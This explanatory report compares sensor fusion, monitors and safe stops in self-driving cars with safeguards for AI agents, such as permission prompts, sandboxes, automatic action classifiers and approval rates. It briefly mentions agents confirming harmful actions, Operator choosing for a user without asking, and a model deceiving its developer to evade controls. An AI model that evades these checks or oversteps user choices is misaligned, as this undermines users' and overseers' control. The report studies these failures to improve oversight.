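Suppose a car's software assigns an 80% chance to an object being a cyclist riding along the next lane and a 20% chance to it being a person crossing, so the odds of crossing are 1 to 4. If each observation of sideways movement is five times as likely for someone crossing, two observations raise the odds to 25 to 4, or 86%. Software that resets to the original odds after each observation never gets past 5 to 4, or 56%. Software that initially keeps only the most likely label may leave out the possibility of a crossing entirely.

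Uber's later decision to keep an object's history when its classification changes follows this logic. Keeping several explanations for each object takes more computation, however. Three explanations for each of ten objects make 59,049 possible scenes, so trackers have to discard the unlikely ones. The planner also cannot brake for every possibility that remains, because the car would hardly move in a busy street.

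*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) notes that when two sensory cues differ strongly, people stop combining them and attribute them to separate causes. AI systems that detect disagreement between inputs typically use it to change weights, abstain or redirect the input, without showing the disagreement to the user.

*MM-StanceDet* (2026) describes one alternative, a system that determines whether a post with an image supports, opposes or is neutral toward something. One agent looks for conflicts between image and text, then three others each argue for one of those positions. Each debater receives the full analysis, so the system doesn't discard any position early. But all three can repeat any mistake in that analysis.

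A simple safeguard for an agent on a computer would be to save each value with its source and date. A note such as "stock 40, Monday's email; stock 25, Thursday's database query" preserves the information the agent needs to explain the difference later, whereas "stock 40" alone does not. There is little direct evidence on how much such notes reduce errors.

### Calibration and abstention

A system that knows how likely it is to be wrong can decide when not to answer. If a mistake costs E and asking a person costs A, it should ask whenever

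(chance of error) × E > A.

If a mistake costs $300 and a check costs $3, an agent should ask for a check whenever the chance of error exceeds 1%. This rule depends on an accurate estimate of that chance. In vehicles, cautious methods such as covariance intersection can keep the estimate from being too low when errors are correlated. But a moving car can't decline to answer, because it has to keep driving, slow down or stop.

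A model's stated confidence is a weak basis for the rule for combining inputs. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 language models and found that the most accurate wasn't the best calibrated. Calibration training doesn't necessarily help. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), researchers altered parts of a model's reasoning, and its confidence in what it had seen barely changed in 64% to 73% of cases. After calibration training, that share rose to 70% to 79%. Signals from inside the model look more promising. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) reports that, on financial documents, one trained probe was confidently wrong in 2% to 12% of cases, compared with 35% to 47% when the model judged its own answer.

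Whether abstaining helps also depends on how abstentions are counted. In *Controlled Acquisition and Abstention in Three-Channel Score Conflicts*, Geng (2026) used artificial scores to represent sound, video and text. One policy started with two scores, requested the third if they were weak or disagreed, and abstained if no two strong scores then matched. It answered 59% of cases and got 92% of those right. A simple majority vote used all three scores and always answered.

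| What counts as correct | Request and abstain | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining is right in cases designated as ambiguous | 79% | 63% |
| Only the other cases count, and abstaining is always wrong | 72% | 83% |

Abstaining is worthwhile when a wrong answer does much more harm than a delay. This is true of many payments but not of most image captions, so neither policy is better in general.

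### Two totals on one invoice

Suppose an agent paying an invoice reads a total of $1,840 from the image but $1,340 from the extracted text. Averaging the two gives $1,590, which is almost certainly wrong.

Choosing one source is better, but the best choice varies. *Found but Not Read* (Xia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding extracted text to page images raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points, but was neutral or harmful for charts and figures.

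To compare the options, suppose the agent misreads 5% of images and the extracted text is wrong for 2% of invoices. Suppose also that the errors are independent and never produce the same wrong total. The two readings would then disagree on 690 out of 10,000 invoices. The table compares the outcome when the agent re-reads the total and pays only if two readings match with the outcomes of the alternatives.

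| Response to a disagreement | Wrong payments | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two totals | 690 | 0 |
| Always use the image | 500 | 0 |
| Always use the text | 200 | 0 |
| Re-read with an independent method that is wrong 3% of the time | 0 | about 30 |
| Re-read the same image in the same way | 400 | 2 |

The last row assumes that the agent repeats an earlier misreading 80% of the time and otherwise reads the total correctly. Re-reading is then twice as bad as always using the text, because the repeated mistake outvotes the correct reading.

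A useful second look therefore has to differ from the first. Xia and colleagues found that giving the model a cropped image of the relevant passage recovered most of the benefit of extracted text, whereas drawing a box around the passage on the full page didn't help. The agent could also use traditional character recognition. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) explains that such software makes practically no use of language patterns, so it is less likely to replace an odd word with a plausible one. Or the agent could add up the line items and tax, which might also show that both readings were correct because one was the total before tax.

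In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) tested a similar approach on real invoices. GPT-4o read each document twice, once to find a specific field and once to list whatever values it found. A classifier then estimated whether the first answer was right, based on whether the two readings agreed, where on the page each came from, and how legible the text was. Given one correct and one wrong answer, the classifier ranked the correct one higher 93% of the time, compared with 74% for measuring agreement across five repeats of the same question and 69% for using the model's stated confidence. On receipts, which it had not been trained on, the classifier scored 86%.

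Legibility was a better signal than agreement between readings. The classifier achieved 90% using only character-recognition signals and 83% using only agreement. An agent should therefore be wary of a blurred total even when both readings match.

Kumar also reports that if people reviewed only the least certain 20% of fields, the rest would be 99.1% correct. That can't be right for this test, because the model read only about 73% of fields correctly. Even if every reviewed field were wrong, no more than 92% of the rest would be correct. A company that relied on the reported figure would therefore review too few invoices.

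## Monitors, operating limits and safe stops

No method of combining inputs can help a car when none of its sensors can detect the road. Vehicles therefore also need safeguards that check the inputs before they are combined, keep the car out of conditions it can't handle, and stop it if something still goes wrong. Most of these safeguards have counterparts in AI agents.

### How early a monitor must warn

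An input monitor estimates whether a sensor's data are good enough to use. It can run simple checks, such as whether images arrive on time, or use a neural network trained to recognize dirt, ice and fog. *VALISENS* (2025), which describes a monitor for car cameras, reports that an object detector's mean average precision fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the camera's condition got worse. The first drop might justify a request to clean the lens, and the second a switch to other sensors or a stop.

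*Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) describes a monitor that produces a camera health score meant to fall before the car starts missing objects. Its developers trained it on 12 kinds of artificial image damage, because collections of real drives rarely record how badly each image is degraded. It is therefore uncertain how well the monitor would handle real condensation or glare.

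A warning also has to leave enough room to respond. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), a vehicle warned two seconds before it reaches a hazard has 60 metres left.

| Response | Distance needed to stop | Warning needed | Speed at the hazard after a 2-second warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes at once at 4 m/s² | 112.5 m | 3.75 s | 46 mph |
| Car brakes at once at 7 m/s² | 64 m | 2.1 s | 17 mph |

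A two-second warning is too short in both cases, and a driver like those in the Tesla crashes would also need time to react.

Earlier warnings usually mean more false alarms. A monitor that checks the camera once a second and wrongly rejects 0.1% of good images raises 3.6 false alarms an hour. Requiring two bad checks in a row would reduce this to about one in 280 hours if the errors were independent, but the car would travel another 30 metres during the extra second. The errors probably aren't independent, since a shadow that causes one false alarm may still be there a second later. Slowing down is a less disruptive response to a doubtful alarm than stopping, and it shortens the distance needed to stop later. At 20 metres per second, a car braking at 4 m/s² needs only 50 metres.

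### Setting and enforcing operating limits

A manufacturer defines a system's operational design domain by choosing the conditions in which it can show that the system works. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The vehicles must recognize conditions such as rain, snow, fog, light levels, lane markings and road type, anticipate when they will leave their operating limits, and stop safely if they reach them. The EU has since amended the regulation.

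A limit can also link several conditions. For a car to be able to stop within the distance d at which it reliably detects obstacles, its speed v has to satisfy

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d,

where t is the response time and a is the deceleration. If fog reduces d to 60 metres, t is 0.5 seconds and a is 4 m/s², the highest safe speed is 20 metres per second, or 45 mph.

Some limits are easy to enforce. Software can compare the car's position with a boundary on a map, and a company can keep its fleet off certain roads, as Waymo did with freeways. A limit on driving in fog is harder to enforce because the software may have to measure the fog with the same camera that the fog impairs. If distant cars fade from the image, the software may overestimate d when it should be reducing it. Weather reports or a different kind of sensor make the check less dependent on the camera.

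### Hazards without a fault

Uber's system reported no sensor failures before the Tempe crash, and the software discarded the pedestrian's past positions because Uber had designed it to. ISO 21448 covers such hazards. Its forerunner, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), covers risks from shortcomings in the intended design and from foreseeable misuse. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken component.

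Under the current version, ISO (2022), developers look for "triggering conditions" that expose weaknesses in the sensors or planning algorithms. They then judge whether the system's response is acceptable and change the design if it isn't. In Tempe, the triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

The standard divides scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* explains that developers must prove that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and that unknown hazardous ones are sufficiently unlikely. The second is difficult to prove, but the share of recorded hazardous events whose trigger appeared only once gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next event will have a new trigger. If testers record 2,000 hazardous events and 40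 of them have a trigger that appeared only once, that chance is about 40/2,000, or 2%. This assumes that future driving will resemble the test drives.

UL 4600 is a US standard for products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. An independent assessor checks the argument. The standard gives developers long lists of possible problems to address, but it doesn't set a maximum rate of missed pedestrians. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI components in vehicles, including errors caused by gaps in the training data. For example, a developer would have to consider whether the data include enough people crossing away from crosswalks.

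These standards mainly govern how developers search for hazards, not how software should combine sensor data. A team could follow ISO 21448 carefully and still overlook an important triggering condition.

### Which command wins

A second, simpler braking system can catch some errors in the main software, but its designers need a rule for conflicting commands. The obvious rule is to follow the harder braking command, so main software that has missed an obstacle can't cancel the backup's response. This rule causes more false alarms, as does braking when either radar or camera reports a hazard. Designers can reduce them by letting the backup brake only when a crash is almost certain, but it may then brake too late to prevent one. Uber avoided the conflict by switching off Volvo's emergency braking.

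After a collision, an autonomous car must either stay put or move to a safer place. The European Commission's 2022 rules require the car to aim to stop after an accident and then to reach a minimal risk condition. It may resume normal operation only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that it is in a safe state. These rules might not have prevented the Cruise car from dragging the pedestrian in San Francisco, because a self-check that relied on the same wrong track could have allowed the car to pull over.

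In a later collision, by contrast, a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, and stopped in its lane almost immediately, according to the NTSB. The student, who had minor injuries, walked to the curb. A remote agent called emergency services and only later directed the car to the side of the road.

### Where to stop

The best place to stop depends on the road and on what has failed. In two examples from BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop at once. Draft UN guidance summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* also mentions leaving the highway or driving to the nearest parking spot. A standard from ISO (2024) has test procedures for only the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

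*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* recommends a hierarchy of stopping states for different kinds of degradation. But to choose among them, the car has to determine which of its parts still work. If it has lost its view to the right without detecting the loss, pulling over to the right may be more dangerous than stopping in the lane.

### When stopping does harm

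A stopped car can block traffic or cause a crash. The San Francisco power outage of December 2025 knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Some Waymos stopped in the middle of intersections, and AP's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes other cars swerving around them. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking each other. Such a blockage is hard to resolve if the company manages each car independently.

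Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed. A sudden rise in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

Requests for help can outpace a fleet's remote agents if cars ask often enough. Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. As a simple model, suppose all 70 are available to the roughly 1,000 cars in San Francisco and each request takes 30 seconds. The agents can then answer 140 requests a minute. If each car asks once an hour, only about 17 requests arrive per minute and there is almost no wait. If each car asks after every five minutes of driving,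 it waits an average of 1.6 minutes for an agent, possibly in an intersection.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so they would proceed more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes a check the company had introduced as a precaution.

Stopped cars can also delay emergency services. NHTSA identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026). California will fine companies whose robotaxis block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026).

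### When remote help is wrong

Remote advice is another input the car has to evaluate. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It prompted a remote agent to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), lists five other vehicles that also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

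Suppose the car's cameras had put the probability that the signals were active at 90%, and remote agents are right 98% of the time. The agent's "No" would reduce the odds that the signals are active from 9:1 to 9:49, which still leaves a 16% chance. The car should stay where it is, since waiting would delay it only a little. If Waymo's software always accepted the agent's answer, this would be modality dominance, with a person as the dominant input. The NTSB hasn't published the car's confidence estimate or how the software weighed the reply.

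All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this claim. None of the companies would disclose how often their cars receive remote help, so outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on it.

### Checks and limits for agents

Agents can also check their inputs before using them, for example by comparing a file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the checksum of the original. A match is strong evidence that the file arrived intact. But the checksums will also match if the export failed before anyone calculated the original checksum, as could have happened with the incomplete March file.

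For agents that work through a screen, *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes a separate "watcher" model that looks at screenshots while the agent is reasoning, just before it acts, and afterwards. The watcher answers fixed questions, such as whether a button looks disabled or whether a click had a visible effect. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) recommends that command-line agents inspect their environment with read-only commands before changing anything, and diagnose each error before continuing.

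An agent's permissions, which determine the files it can open, the programs it can run and how much it can spend, are its closest equivalent to an operational design domain. Anthropic says that running its coding agent, Claude Code, in a sandbox (an isolated environment) is safe but requires new settings for each added capability. Removing all permission checks avoids that upkeep but offers no protection. Asking the user to approve actions is a compromise between the two.

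Unlike robotaxi passengers, users of AI agents can loosen these limits and often do. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

### Do agents pause when they should?

Most agents run a task from start to finish, and the user inspects only the result, according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025). That check comes too late if the agent has already sent an email or deleted a database.

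Pausing only before irreversible actions would require few interruptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions would pause once or twice. However, Anthropic's own model made the classifications. Half the actions were also in software engineering, so the share may be higher in other work.

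But an agent may not use a pause well. *SEAM* (2026) recreated the exact state of agents that had reached a final review page. One copy of each agent continued normally, and the other was first asked to choose between submitting and stopping. The question reduced harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points and lowered performance on harmless tasks by less than 3 points.

The effect depended on where the warning appeared. When it was on the review page, agents chose to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks, and harmful confirmations fell by 17 to 27 points. When agents had read the warning in an email several steps earlier, they chose to stop only 2% to 14% of the time, and the question had almost no effect. A pause might therefore work better if the software repeated the relevant facts from earlier steps.

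Agents can also pause too often. *Morae* (2025) counts a pause as correct only if it comes at the step where the user has a choice to make, and counts an earlier one as a false alarm. In its example of a missed pause, a user asked OpenAI's Operator for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, and Operator put one in the cart without offering a choice. *Affora* (2026) found that extra confirmation steps made tasks take more work for agents, but it didn't measure whether the steps prevented harm.

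Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. That is what a well-calibrated agent would do, but Anthropic warns that Claude Code may still ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

### Do people check what they approve?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Anthropic's research vendor replaced one request during a coding task with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier that automatically reviews each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

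Adding human review to the automatic check would have helped very little. The testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%. The testers rejected 5% of the missed commands, compared with 15% of those the classifier blocked, so the two safeguards seem to share some weaknesses.

Anthropic has a stake in these results because it was making the automatic check the default. The testers might also have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. Still, the drop over long sessions fits Koopman's warning about supervisors who get used to correct behaviour. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that people pay more attention when there is more to judge.

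The automatic check also differs from sensor fusion in that it looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It could accept a payment of $1,340 to the right supplier even if the invoice is for $1,840, because catching that error requires comparing the inputs.

### Reporting incidents

Companies must report many minor vehicle crashes in the United States, but laws on AI incidents cover only much more serious events.

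| | NHTSA's crash order | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 2021 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Vehicle manufacturers and operators | Developers of the largest AI models | Large developers of such models |
| Trigger | Crash with the automated system engaged | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Usual deadline | Five days, or monthly for lesser crashes | 15 days | 72 hours |

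California law treats a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. Critical safety incidents also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law also counts a near miss in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours.

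Neither law would require a report when an agent pays a bill twice or leaves March out of the annual sales. The model's developer must report incidents, but the company using the agent may be the only one to discover such a mistake. So there will be no official count of these errors, not even an incomplete one like NHTSA's count of crashes.

New international rules will require more records from automated vehicles. A UN forum approved them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They will take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Manufacturers will have to store safety data and continuously report on performance, according to UN News (2026). But SAE noted in *ADS* (2026), a proposal from before the vote,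 that the text didn't require a report when a car completes its stop in an unsafe place.

Keeping more records doesn't necessarily help investigators find fusion failures. The EU's 2022 list of required data includes every safety stop, every request for remote help and the software version, but not what each sensor detected. Agent developers could keep more useful records fairly easily by storing the exact text and screenshots an agent received before each payment. An investigator could then replay the decision with one input changed.
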